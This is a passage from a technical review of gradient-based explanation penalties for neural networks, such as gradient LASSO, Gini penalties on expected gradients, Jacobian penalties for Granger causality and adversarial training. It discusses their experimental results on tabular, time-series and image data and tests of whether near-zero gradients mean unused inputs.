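The experiment used data from NHANES I, an American health survey of the 1970s. The task was to predict whether each of about 13,000 people was still alive ten years later, from 35 variables that became 118 features once each category had its own column. Each of 200 runs drew a random sample of only 100 people for training, to imitate a shortage of data, and another 100 for choosing the strength of each penalty from 121 values. The rest were used for testing.

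One of the alternatives they tested was an L1 penalty on input gradients, which they describe as similar to the neural LASSO but aimed at global sparsity. They averaged each feature's absolute gradient over the examples and then added up the averages. However, the order of the two steps makes no difference:

Σ_i (1/n) Σ_j |g_ji| = (1/n) Σ_j ‖g_j‖₁

where g_ji is the gradient entry for feature i at example j. The right side is the average L1 norm that gradient LASSO uses, and it favours global sparsity no more than local sparsity. Their version differs only in penalising the gradient of the network's output instead of the uniform-guess cross-entropy, so it comes close to an independent test of gradient LASSO.

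The supplement shows average AUCs only as bar charts, but it gives the t statistic for each comparison with the Gini penalty on expected gradients. The t statistic is the average difference in AUC over the 200 samples divided by its standard error, and positive values favour the Gini penalty.

| Alternative | t for AUC | t for sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 11.5 | 34.0 |
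| Gini on input gradients | 15.1 | 12.6 |
| Dropout | 17.1 | 41.7 |
| L1 on input gradients | 18.3 | 40.0 |
| No penalty | 22.2 | 45.8 |

The L1 penalty on input gradients did clearly worse than the Gini penalty on expected gradients. With 200 samples, a t-statistic of 18.3 means that the average difference in AUC was 1.3 times the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were roughly normal, the Gini penalty gave the higher AUC on about nine samples in ten. Under the same assumption, it beat an L1 penalty on the weights, the simplest alternative and the closest competitor, on only about six in ten.

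The rows in between show the separate effects of the penalty and the attribution. Replacing either the Gini index with an L1 norm or expected gradients with input gradients lowered the AUC. The choice of penalty seems to have affected sparsity more than the choice of attribution did. These comparisons are only rough, because a t statistic also depends on how much the difference varies between samples.

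The sparsity column is less informative than it looks, because it measures the Gini index of global attributions, which the winning method optimises. Gradient LASSO is meant to produce a short list of features for each person, and the experiment does not measure the length of those lists. The AUC column is a fairer test, but only of networks with very little data and training. All 100 training examples fitted into one batch, so 100 epochs amounted to 100 steps. The original 2019 version, which did not include the penalty on input gradients, reports that unpenalised, weight-penalised and Gini-penalised networks could all reach an AUC of 0.85 when trained on far more of the data.

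Input gradients may have been at a disadvantage because most of the features are binary. At least 84 of the 118 must be columns for categories, which take only two values, and the gradient at either value can miss the effect of switching between them. The experiment does not test this explanation, but repeating the experiment with only the continuous measurements would show whether the gap narrows.

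### Time series with a known graph

Time series allow a more direct check, because researchers can simulate data in which they know which inputs matter. *Jacobian Regularizer-based Neural Granger Causality* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses a gradient penalty to find which series Granger-cause others. One series Granger-causes a second if its past values help predict the second better than the second's own past does alone. This need not reflect a physical cause.

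Their network predicts the next value of every series from the recent values of all of them. Its Jacobian is a matrix with one row per predicted series, and each row is the input gradient of that prediction. Suppose that

x_t = 0.5x_{t−1} + 0.3y_{t−1}  and  y_t = 0.8y_{t−1}

The Jacobian then has the rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0, 0.8). The zero means the past of x does not help predict y. Zhou and colleagues add either the L1 norm of this matrix or its squared L2 norm to the squared prediction error. The L1 version is gradient LASSO for a model that predicts numbers, with one gradient for each output.

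They rank the possible connections by the size of their Jacobian entries and compare the ranking with the true graph, using the AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The AUPRC is more demanding when true connections are rare, because random guessing scores only about the share of possible connections that are real. Each table cell gives the AUC and then the AUPRC. The linear data have 100 series, Lorenz-96 is a chaotic system used as a simple model of the atmosphere, and the brain scans are simulated recordings of 15 regions.

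| Method | Linear | Lorenz-96 | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty on the Jacobian | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.995, 0.994 | 0.845, 0.707 |
| Squared L2 penalty on the Jacobian | 0.984, 0.960 | 0.992, 0.989 | 0.898, 0.749 |
| cMLP (sparse first-layer weights, one network per series) | 0.940, 0.851 | 0.984, 0.968 | 0.875, 0.726 |

The L1 penalty recovered the linear graph perfectly and the chaotic one almost perfectly. On the brain scans, where 14.67% of possible connections are real, it did far better than chance but worse than either alternative. The squared penalty does not favour exact zeros, so its success suggests that shrinking irrelevant derivatives below the relevant ones is enough for a good ranking.

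Zhou and colleagues also trained the same networks without a Jacobian penalty. On the brain scans, the squared penalty raised the AUPRC from 0.266 to 0.749 in a network without residual layers, but only from 0.227 to 0.329 in one with five. On Lorenz-96, it raised the AUPRC of the network with five residual layers from 0.959 to 0.989. It also reduced that network's error on unseen data from 0.109 to 0.083, although the error on the training data rose. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons with the L1 penalty.

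The main drawback of the L1 version is that it is slow to compute, because its norm requires the gradient of every output, whereas a random combination of the outputs is enough to estimate the squared norm. With 100 series, one pass through the training data took 9.8 seconds with the L1 penalty and 0.033 seconds with the squared one. Gradient LASSO for classifiers avoids this problem because the uniform-guess cross-entropy is a single number, however many classes there are.

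Results were weaker on more realistic data, for which Zhou and colleagues report results only for the squared penalty. On five simulated gene networks, its AUC ranged from 0.56 to 0.68. They say the neural networks overfit because there were only 966 time points for 100 genes. On three benchmarks that imitate real measurements, the AUC was 0.93 for air quality, 0.73 for traffic and 0.75 for medical data.

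Even in the successful cases, the learned entries are rarely exactly zero, so turning a ranking into a list of connections requires a cut-off. To set one, Zhou and colleagues cut the series into pieces and shift them against one another, which destroys the real dependencies. They train 50 networks on such data and place the cut-off two standard deviations above the average entry. This is slower than using the fixed cut-off in D_eff, but it bases the cut-off on the size of the entries that appear when the data has no real dependencies.

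These experiments are the best evidence in this group that a penalised gradient can identify the right inputs, but they test global explanations. The Lorenz-96 equations show the difference. The rate of change of series i is

(x_{i+1} − x_{i−2})x_{i−1} − x_i + F

where F is a constant. The derivative with respect to x_{i+1} is x_{i−1}, which passes through zero from time to time. At such a moment, a gradient explanation would leave out x_{i+1}, although it matters at almost every other time. A single graph for the whole series can include the connection because other moments reveal it, but an explanation of one prediction has no other moments to draw on. The inputs are also continuous, so the data cover the space between high and low values much better than in a table of categories.

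### Related work since 2025

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of gradient LASSO on tabular data. Two papers from these years derive explanations from gradients but do not penalise the gradients.

*Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) removes connections from a ReLU network and then uses the gradient at each example as a set of local linear coefficients. If no remaining path links an input to the output, the prediction cannot depend on that input, so the gradient with respect to that input is exactly zero at every example. A zero gradient at a single example does not rule out that the prediction depends on the input elsewhere.

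*AGOP-IxG* (2026) filters attributions for tabular data using information about how gradients vary together. Its benchmark compares the filter with InputXGradient, Integrated Gradients and two methods that do not rely on gradients alone, SHAP and LIME. All four baselines explain an already trained model, so the comparison does not show whether training for sparse gradients would make the explanations more accurate.

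## Experiments on image classifiers

Ross and colleagues also tested gradient LASSO on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The penalty made explanations much shorter on MNIST but hardly changed them on CIFAR-10. For both datasets they used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. An MNIST image has 784 input values, one per pixel. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072, with a red, a green and a blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels.

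| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | D_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | No penalty | 99.3% | 408 |
| MNIST | Gradient LASSO | 99.1% | 166 |
| CIFAR-10 | No penalty | 80.9% | 1,472 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradient LASSO | 79.3% | 1,432 |

On MNIST, the share of inputs that count towards D_eff fell from 52% to 21%, and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the share fell only from 48% to 47%, and accuracy fell by 1.6 points. Ross and colleagues describe the penalised networks' gradients as smaller, sparser and easier to relate to the images, but a one-point drop in the share is little evidence that the CIFAR-10 gradients are sparser.

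The blank margins of MNIST images may explain much of the difference between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The outermost pixels are black in nearly every MNIST image, so the training loss hardly depends on how the network responds to changes in them. A network trained without the penalty can therefore have almost any gradient at those pixels, and the penalty can shrink these gradients without making the predictions worse. CIFAR-10 photographs fill the frame, so nearly every pixel carries some information in some image.

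Convolution also makes it harder to ignore an input. The sepsis network could ignore a laboratory value by shrinking that value's weights in the first layer, but a convolutional network cannot do this for one pixel because it applies the same filter weights at every position. It can ignore a position only in later layers, where fully connected units have separate weights for different parts of the image.

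The problem persisted with a deeper network. In *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross compared L1 and L2 gradient penalties on CIFAR-10 using VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network. The L1-penalised gradients were not significantly sparser than the L2-penalised ones. Since an L2 penalty doesn't favour zeros, this suggests that the L1 penalty was shrinking gradients without selecting pixels. Ross doubted that sparsity over pixels was fully achievable, or even desirable, for such images.

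### Why single pixels are poor units of explanation

Someone explaining why a photograph shows a bird would point to a wing or a beak, which covers many pixels. A single pixel carries little information, and its neighbours usually have similar values, so it is useful for a network to combine many pixels instead of choosing one.

Suppose the brightness of an area distinguishes two classes, and each pixel in the area equals this brightness plus independent noise of standard deviation 1. A classifier could compute its log-odds from one pixel, the average of a 3×3 patch, or the average of two such patches. The table compares these options under the L1 norm and the patch penalty of Gong and colleagues, which sums the L2 norms of the gradient in each patch.

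| What the log-odds follow | L1 norm of gradient | Patch penalty | D_eff | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of one patch | 1 | 0.33 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Average of two patches | 1 | 0.33 | 18 | 0.24 |

The L1 norm is the same in all three rows, so gradient LASSO does not favour the single pixel. Averaging lowers the cross-entropy because it reduces noise, which improves predictions. The penalised network should therefore keep using many pixels, and a stronger penalty will mostly make it less confident.

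The patch penalty fits this situation better. It is three times as large for a single pixel as for the average of a patch, so it encourages the network to use a patch as a whole. Gong and colleagues tested it, along with their L1 and elastic-net penalties, on synthetic images and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs.

They report that sparsity learned in training preserves the fidelity of the explanations better than removing small entries from a finished network's gradient. This makes sense, because deleting entries changes the displayed explanation but leaves the network just as sensitive to the corresponding pixels. Patches are still a crude unit, because a fixed grid of squares does not follow the outline of a wing, and someone has to choose their size in advance.

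### Noise in gradient maps

People usually view an image classifier's gradient as a saliency map, a picture in which brighter pixels have larger gradient entries. For ordinary networks, these maps often look like scattered specks. *SmoothGrad* (2017) offers two possible explanations. The network may rely on pixels scattered across the image, in which case the map is faithful but hard to read, or the raw gradient may be a poor measure of importance.

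To reduce the specks, *SmoothGrad* adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) attribute the specks to irrelevant features that pass through ReLU units, and instead remove small contributions layer by layer during the backward pass. Both methods change the map but not the network, so if the network does rely on scattered pixels, a cleaner map will hide this.

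In *L1-Norm Gradient Penalty for Noise Reduction of Attribution Maps*, Kiritoshi, Tanno and Izumitani (2019) changed the network instead. Like Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, they added an L1 penalty on gradients to the training loss. They tested it on CIFAR-10. They wanted to reduce noise in attribution maps, which they said was high for networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over a batch of examples.

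*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes how batch normalisation could affect attributions. Centring a layer's values around zero effectively randomises their signs, which determine whether each value's weighted contribution to the next layer is positive or negative. Information about which class a contribution supports then moves into the biases, where attribution methods that track contributions may miss it.

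Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez used batch normalisation after every layer except the pooling layers in both their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, so it cannot explain why gradient LASSO succeeded only on MNIST. But during training, batch normalisation makes each prediction depend slightly on the other images in the batch, while the trained network uses fixed averages. The gradient that the penalty shrinks therefore differs slightly from the one a person later sees. Nobody seems to have measured how much this difference affects gradient LASSO.

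*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) treats it as uncertain whether the specks reflect real features of the model or the limits of the attribution method. A gradient penalty has one advantage in either case, because the map is the plain gradient of the network that makes the predictions, and no smoothing step can introduce a difference between the map and the network.

### Sparser attributions from adversarial training

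Chalasani and colleagues compared how much adversarial training and an L1 penalty on a network's weights increase the sparsity of attributions. They used Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, which both divide the change in the output from its value at a reference input among the features. The table gives the rise in the average Gini index and the loss of accuracy, both relative to an ordinary network. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing.

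| Dataset | Training | Gini rise, Integrated Gradients | Gini rise, DeepSHAP | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Adversarial, ε = 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| MNIST | L1 on weights | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 4.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | L1 on weights | 0.008 | 0.003 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ε = 1.0 | 0.081 | not measured | 0.57 |
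| CIFAR-10 | L1 on weights | 0.022 | not measured | 1.51 |

The two ε values for the greyscale datasets are consistent with pixel values between 0 and 1. The ε of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 presumably means one step out of 255, because on a 0-to-1 scale it would let the adversary turn any photograph into any other.

On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network was both sparser and more accurate than the one with the weight penalty. On the other two datasets it was sparser but less accurate. When Chalasani and colleagues varied ε and the strength of the weight penalty, adversarial training gave the better combination of accuracy and sparsity across the settings they plotted.

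The weight penalty did nearly as well as adversarial training in the logistic regression models. On a tabular mushroom dataset, both methods raised the Gini index by 0.06. On a tabular spam dataset, adversarial training raised it by 0.17 and the weight penalty by 0.15. Sparse weights give sparse attributions in these one-layer models, but in a deep network a few remaining weights can still connect every pixel to the output.

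A rise of 0.08 in the Gini index is modest. If m of D inputs shared the attribution equally and the others received none, the index would be 1 − m/D. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs, a rise of 0.081 would then mean that about 250 fewer inputs shared the attribution. Real attributions are not so evenly divided, so this figure is only a rough guide to the scale.

Chalasani and colleagues did not test a direct penalty on the gradient, so their results also don't show what one would do. If the reference is a black image, Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel zero attribution, even if the network is very sensitive to that pixel.

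### How sparsity changes with the perturbation budget

Lunk and colleagues measured the gradients themselves. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with several values of ε, using five random starts for each value. The results hardly varied between starts. They also examined larger ResNet50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet.

On both datasets, gradients became sparser as ε increased, as measured both by the number of entries below a fixed threshold and by Hoyer sparsity. Larger values of ε reduced accuracy on unaltered images. With small values, however, accuracy stayed close to that of an ordinary network, while the gradient's L1 norm was much lower and its sparsity higher.

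Two further experiments on CIFAR-10 helped isolate the cause of the sparsity. Stronger weight decay had little effect on Hoyer sparsity. Training against an L2-bounded adversary, which to first order penalises the gradient's L2 norm, did not make the gradients sparser, and Hoyer sparsity fell as the adversary's budget grew. Of the three methods, only training against an L∞-bounded adversary, the counterpart of an L1 penalty, made the gradients sparser. The experiments do not test the limit in Lunk and colleagues' theorem because the dataset stayed the same size.

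They also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, which is closer to the setting of their theorem. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 with ordinary training (with or without weight decay), 0.20 with adversarial training, and 0.22 with the theorem's penalty on changes in the network's output.

A list of 3,072 independent random values from a normal distribution has a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.21. The ordinary networks' gradients were less sparse than this random noise, and adversarial training only raised their sparsity to about the same level as the noise. Even then, the gradients were far from concentrated on a few pixels.

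In an ImageNet network trained with ε = 1/255, most gradient entries were much closer to zero than in an ordinary network, but very few were exactly zero.

In one of their examples, they plotted the gradients of the logits for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" on a photograph of a hummingbird. The adversarially trained networks produced sparse, structured maps for these classes too. A clean map is therefore not a sign that the network has found good evidence for the class. Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out that the gradient of a single logit need not reflect how the classifier decides at all.

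### The cost of relying on few pixels

A network that is made to depend heavily on a few pixels can become fragile. Duan and colleagues (2023) showed that L∞ adversarial training makes attributions more unequal across pixels, and that the resulting network can make more errors than an ordinary one when a few of its most important pixels are corrupted or covered. *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) repeats these tests and proposes a remedy.

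One kind of test adds strong random noise to the pixels with the highest attributions, or replaces them with noise. The other covers squares around those pixels with black, grey or white. Chen and colleagues used the input gradient as the attribution and tested ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes.

In their remedy, input gradient distillation, they train a network adversarially and reward it for having input gradients that point in the same direction as those of an ordinary trained network. The reward uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, so it changes how the gradient spreads over the pixels without directly changing its size. The table gives their results on ImageNet-100, with the strongest reward in the last column.

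| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 87.3% | 70.7% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy on adversarial images | 0% | 33.3% | 31.2% |
| Gini index of the gradient | 0.544 | 0.933 | 0.694 |
| L1 norm, relative to ordinary training | 100% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Errors after black occlusion | 17.6% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| Errors after white occlusion | 13.7% | 40.8% | 24.2% |

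Some of the error rates after occlusion are lower than the same network's error rate on clean images, so they must count only images that the network classified correctly before occlusion. Adversarial training nearly doubled the errors after black occlusion and tripled those after white occlusion. Distillation removed most of the increase under black occlusion and about 60% of the increase under white, but slightly reduced adversarial accuracy. With noise on the important pixels, distillation cut the error rate from around 70% to around 10%.

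Chen and colleagues explain the fragility with a linear model. If independent noise of standard deviation σ is added to a set of pixels, the variance of the change in the output is σ² times the sum of the squared weights on those pixels. Suppose 100 pixels have absolute weights that add up to 1. The change in the output then has a standard deviation of 0.1σ if the weights are equal, and σ if one pixel has all the weight. The same argument would apply to gradient LASSO wherever it concentrated the gradient, although the penalty also makes the gradient smaller, which reduces sensitivity to noise.

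Unequal gradients are only part of the explanation. The ordinary network had much larger squared gradients than the adversarially trained one, yet it withstood the strong noise better. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its confidence, which averaged 97% on correctly classified images, compared with 77% for the adversarially trained network. Overturning a more confident prediction takes a larger change. Another remedy, CutOut, blanks out random squares during training. It lowered the error rate after black occlusion from 32% to 21% but barely helped against white occlusion. The Gini index remained almost as high, at 0.924.

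The fragility also depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, adversarial training raised the Gini index only from 0.530 to 0.666, and the adversarially trained network made fewer errors after occlusion than the ordinary one. With black squares, its error rate was 40%, against 56% for the ordinary network. Chen and colleagues suspect that concentration matters more in images with more pixels. Even on ImageNet-100, adversarial training helped against weaker noise spread over the whole image. At a medium noise level, the ordinary network misclassified 66% of the images and the adversarially trained one 38%.

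The occlusion results partly support using input gradients to explain predictions. Covering the pixels with the largest gradients often changes the prediction, so the network depends on them.

### Why the results on CIFAR-10 differ

To first order, adversarial training adds an L1 gradient penalty, as gradient LASSO does. On CIFAR-10, however, adversarial training made attributions clearly sparser, while gradient LASSO barely changed D_eff. The experiments used different networks, measures and losses, and neither Ross and colleagues nor the later studies compared the two methods directly.

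The choice of attribution method cannot be the whole reason. Chalasani and colleagues used Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10, but Lunk and colleagues found the same trend in raw gradients. Batch normalisation does not prevent sparsity either, because standard residual networks such as ResNet18 use it too.

Sparsity also does not seem to require penalising the loss on the true label. In the frog and ship experiment, the penalty on changes in the network's output gave slightly higher sparsity than adversarial training. But that experiment used only two classes and a shallow network, so the choice of output could still matter with ten classes and more layers.

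The distillation results also show that a small L1 norm does not guarantee a sparse gradient. The two adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-100 had almost the same L1 norm, but their Gini indices were 0.933 and 0.694. A penalty can therefore shrink the norm and still leave the gradient spread over many pixels, as the 3×3 patch example suggests.

D_eff and the Gini index measure sparsity differently, which might explain part of the gap. Suppose a gradient has ten equal entries, and training then shrinks nine of them to 0.11 times the size of the tenth. The Gini index rises from 0 to 0.40, but D_eff remains 10 because every entry is still above the cut-off of one tenth of the largest. Computing D_eff for adversarially trained networks would show whether something similar happens on CIFAR-10.

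Ross and colleagues' penalty may also have been too weak. They lost only 1.6 points of accuracy, and they report neither the size of the gradients nor results for a stronger penalty. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-100, by comparison, adversarial training with ε = 8/255 reduced the gradient's L1 norm to 2.4% of its ordinary value and lowered accuracy from 78% to 58%. But Chalasani and colleagues obtained sparser attributions and lost only 0.57 points, so sparsity does not always require a large loss of accuracy.

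The uniform-guess cross-entropy may make the task harder when there are many classes, because even a class with a probability near zero keeps its weight of −1/K in the penalty. A pixel that affects only the "truck" logit therefore adds to the penalty on a photograph of a cat, and shrinking the gradient means reducing the influence of pixels on all ten logits. In adversarial training, a class with a probability near zero has almost no weight unless it is the correct one. But MNIST also has ten classes, and gradient LASSO worked well there, so this could be at most part of the explanation.

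Finally, the penalty may have shrunk the gradients only at the training images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* notes that gradients in ReLU networks can change sharply between images that look identical to a person. Adversarial training would expose some of the nearby steep directions, because it evaluates the loss at perturbed images. If this explains the weak result on CIFAR-10, the penalised network's gradients should be noticeably sparser at training images than at new ones. Measuring D_eff separately on each set would test this.

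## Tests of faithfulness: whether a near-zero gradient means an unused input

A penalised network can depend on inputs whose gradient entries are close to zero, even when its gradients are as sparse on new examples as on the training examples. A gradient describes only what happens when an input changes slightly. To find out whether a network uses an input, researchers have to make a larger change, such as removing the input or replacing its value, and see what happens to the prediction. Most published tests of this kind used networks trained without gradient LASSO, but they show several ways a gradient can be misleading.

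### The case for trusting the gradient

The input gradient is the network's exact derivative, and gradient LASSO makes it sparser by changing the network itself, not just the displayed explanation. A faithful explanation should change when researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, summarise earlier tests of this kind, which plain gradients passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produces better-looking pictures, but they stayed much the same whatever the weights were.

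Exactness is a weak guarantee, though, because every penalty on gradients preserves it. In *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers so that their plain gradients would resemble their guided ones. The resulting gradient is still the network's exact derivative, even though training made it more like a kind of map that fails the randomisation test. Similarly, a sparse gradient is exact whether the network ignores the inputs with near-zero gradients or is only flat with respect to them at that point.

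*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* states the assumption behind such penalties, which is that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them should change that behaviour. It also concedes that gradients can be too small to be informative far from the decision boundary, where most confident predictions are.

### An input that decides everything and has almost no gradient

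Suppose a feature x₁ is always −1 or +1, and a model's log-odds are 4·tanh(5x₁) + 0.05x₂. Tanh rises from −1 to +1 and is nearly flat at both ends. The table compares this saturated model with a linear one, whose log-odds are 4x₁ + 0.05x₂, at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0.

| | Saturated model | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first class | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Probability after flipping x₁ to −1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
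| Gradient of the log-odds | (0.004, 0.05) | (4, 0.05) |
| Gradient LASSO penalty, before multiplying by λ_∇ | 0.026 | 1.95 |
| Features that count towards D_eff | x₂ only | x₁ only |

The two models make almost identical predictions for every example that can occur, so no accuracy test could distinguish them. They have the same D_eff, but their explanations point to opposite features, and only the linear model's explanation correctly identifies what determines the prediction.

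The penalty is about 75 times smaller for the saturated model, which is the wrong one. That model's cross-entropy is higher by less than 0.00001, so even a λ_∇ of 0.0001 is enough to make its total loss lower. As in the earlier example of a word that is either present or absent, nearly all of the saturated model's slope lies where there are no examples, so the penalty never applies to it.

Whether training finds such a solution depends on the activation function. Suppose the log-odds are 4·tanh(wx₁) and training adjusts only w. While w is small, the penalty pushes it towards zero, which would remove the feature. Once w exceeds about 0.87, the curve has begun to level off at the examples, and the penalty pushes w upwards, as the cross-entropy does. The penalty can therefore push a network of tanh units into saturation. It doesn't do this in a ReLU network, where it only favours smaller slopes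 among the units that are on. Ross and colleagues used ReLU units, which avoids this problem.

Weight decay discourages responses that are flat at the data points, but only weakly when a feature takes just two values. One ReLU unit can produce the linear model's response to x₁, with a weight decay penalty of at least 4. Two units can produce a response that starts to rise just after −1 and levels off just before +1, with a slope of 4.4 in between and a penalty of at least 8.8. This second response has a little over twice the weight decay penalty, but it removes x₁ from the gradient penalty completely. The total loss is therefore lower for this response unless weight decay is strong compared with the gradient penalty.

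### How far a zero derivative reaches

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) makes this argument in general form. It studies the method of *Right for the Right Reasons*, in which an expert marks irrelevant features and training penalises the squared gradients with respect to those features. Its theorem concerns a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) with two input features. Each feature has a length scale, the distance over which the function's values typically change.

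The theorem assumes that the derivative with respect to the second feature is exactly zero at every training example, which is more than any penalty can achieve. Moving that feature by δ can still change the output, and the theorem gives a lower bound on the change that grows with δ and with the expected value of 1/(length scale)². Long length scales make the bound small, but they also mean a very smooth function. In a neural network, weight decay cannot smooth the response to one input alone, so it also makes the network less able to respond to the inputs it needs.

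The bound omits constants, so it does not give the size of the effect. The table shows the size for one training example and one feature, when the function's values have a standard deviation of 1. It lists the standard deviation of the change in output as the feature moves away from its value in the example.

| Distance moved, in length scales | Derivative unconstrained | Derivative zero at the example |
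|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The zero derivative makes the change almost twelve times smaller over a tenth of a length scale, but makes no difference over three length scales.

Heo and colleagues found the same behavior in a small neural network trained on points in a plane, with a penalty on the gradient with respect to the vertical coordinate. The decision boundary ran vertically past each training point, as the penalty required, but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

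They then tested networks on images by changing the features that the expert had marked. In their version of Decoy-MNIST, each digit sits next to a patch whose colour indicates the correct label during training and a wrong one at test time. The digit and patch swap places at random. For photographs of healthy and diseased leaves, they replaced the background with an average pixel value. For skin lesions, they compared images with and without a coloured patch that appears only beside harmless ones. Each cell gives the average accuracy, then the worst-group accuracy, in per cent.

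| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1, 10.5 | 71.3, 54.8 | 77.3, 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty on marked features | 72.5, 46.2 | 72.4, 68.2 | 76.4, 60.2 |
| Adversarial changes to marked features | 67.6, 51.4 | 79.8, 78.5 | 78.7, 64.4 |
| Both | 96.9, 95.8 | 79.4, 76.7 | 79.6, 67.5 |

The gradient penalty reduced the networks' dependence on the marked features. On the leaf images, it raised worst-group accuracy without the background by 13 points, while training against finite changes raised it by 24. Heo and colleagues suspect that some of this gap comes from the penalty making the network worse at using the leaf itself, because the penalised network's important pixels were confined to a small part of the leaf.

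The skin lesion results suggest that the network still depended somewhat on the patches even with the gradient penalty. The ordinary network correctly classified 96.5% of harmless lesions with a patch and 55.9% of those without. With the penalty, the figures were 99.0% and 67.1%, so the gap narrowed only from 41 points to 32. But images with patches tend to be easier to classify for other reasons too, so the patches may not explain all of the remaining gap.

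On Decoy-MNIST, the size of the gradient was a poor guide to dependence. The median length of the gradient over the decoy half of the training images was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty. It was 6.7, almost 3,000 times as large, with a form of training that guarantees correct predictions over a range of changes. Yet the two networks had similar accuracy when the decoys were misleading, at 72.5% and 68.1%. The gradient penalty had also shrunk the response to the digit, and the ratio of the decoy gradient to the digit gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the guaranteed training. We therefore need to compare a near-zero entry with the other entries, as D_eff does, before concluding that the input is unused.

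Gradient LASSO penalises the absolute values of input gradients instead of their squares, and it does so for every feature instead of a marked few. The theorem still applies despite these differences, because it already assumes that the derivatives are exactly zero at the training examples.

### Scores on a benchmark of removal tests

Removal tests can also compare gradients with other attributions on the same model. In *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) scored four attribution methods on 18 such tests as part of their work on expected gradients. One of the tests is called "Keep Positive with Mean masking".

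1. Rank the features of an example from the least positive attribution to the most positive.
2. Replace the first feature with its average value and record the model's output. Continue down the list until every feature has its average value.
3. Plot the outputs and measure the area under the curve. A good ranking first masks the features that hold the output down, so the output stays high for longer.

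A linear model might compute 2x₁ + x₂ − 3x₃ from features that each average zero. For the example (−1, 2, −1), the output is 3, and the features contribute −2, 2 and 3. Masking the features in order of contribution, lowest first, removes x₁, then x₂, then x₃. The output goes from 3 to 5, 3 and 0, and the area under the curve is 9.5. The gradient is (2, 1, −3), so masking in order of gradient reverses the sequence. The output then goes from 3 to 0, −2 and 0, and the area is −0.5.

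The gradient scores badly here even though it describes the model correctly. It gives the effect of raising each feature, whereas the test checks whether the feature's current value raises or lowers the output. Raising x₃ would lower the output, but x₃ is below its average, so its current value adds 3 to the output.

Twelve of the tests depend on the sign of the attribution in this way, and six use only its absolute size. The table gives the range of scores on data with 60 features and a target that is a linear function of them. Some of the features come in groups of three that are almost identical.

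| Attribution | Signed tests | Absolute tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 3.53 to 3.97 | 0.88 to 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.37 to 3.92 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Plain gradient | −0.11 to 0.12 | 0.62 to 0.89 |
| Random numbers | −0.11 to 0.11 | 0.28 to 0.72 |

On the signed tests, the plain gradient did no better than random numbers. The linear example suggests that this is mostly because the gradient measures something different from what those tests measure. A second dataset, whose features were independent of one another, supports that reading. The plain gradient again scored near zero on the signed tests, but it reached 0.90 to 0.99 on the absolute ones, close to the 0.94 to 1.02 of expected gradients.

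The absolute tests matter more for gradient LASSO, because D_eff also ignores signs. Their results are fairly encouraging for independent features and less so for near-copies. But training on a linear target is unlikely to make a model saturate, and these models had no gradient penalty to push them toward saturation, so the benchmark hardly tests the failure in the tanh example.

Erion and colleagues also argue that penalties on gradients move the local decision boundary but often leave the model's underlying decisions unchanged. Two of their experiments support this. In one, they penalised differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 photographs. With expected gradients, the trained network was more than twice as accurate as an ordinary one under heavy noise, though its accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%. The same penalty on plain gradients did not give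 this robustness. In the other, they penalised differences between the attributions of interacting genes in a network that predicts how leukaemia responds to drugs. The penalty improved predictions with expected gradients, but not significantly with plain gradients. Both penalties encourage smoothness instead of sparsity, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about gradient LASSO.

### Large gradients on inputs the prediction does not need

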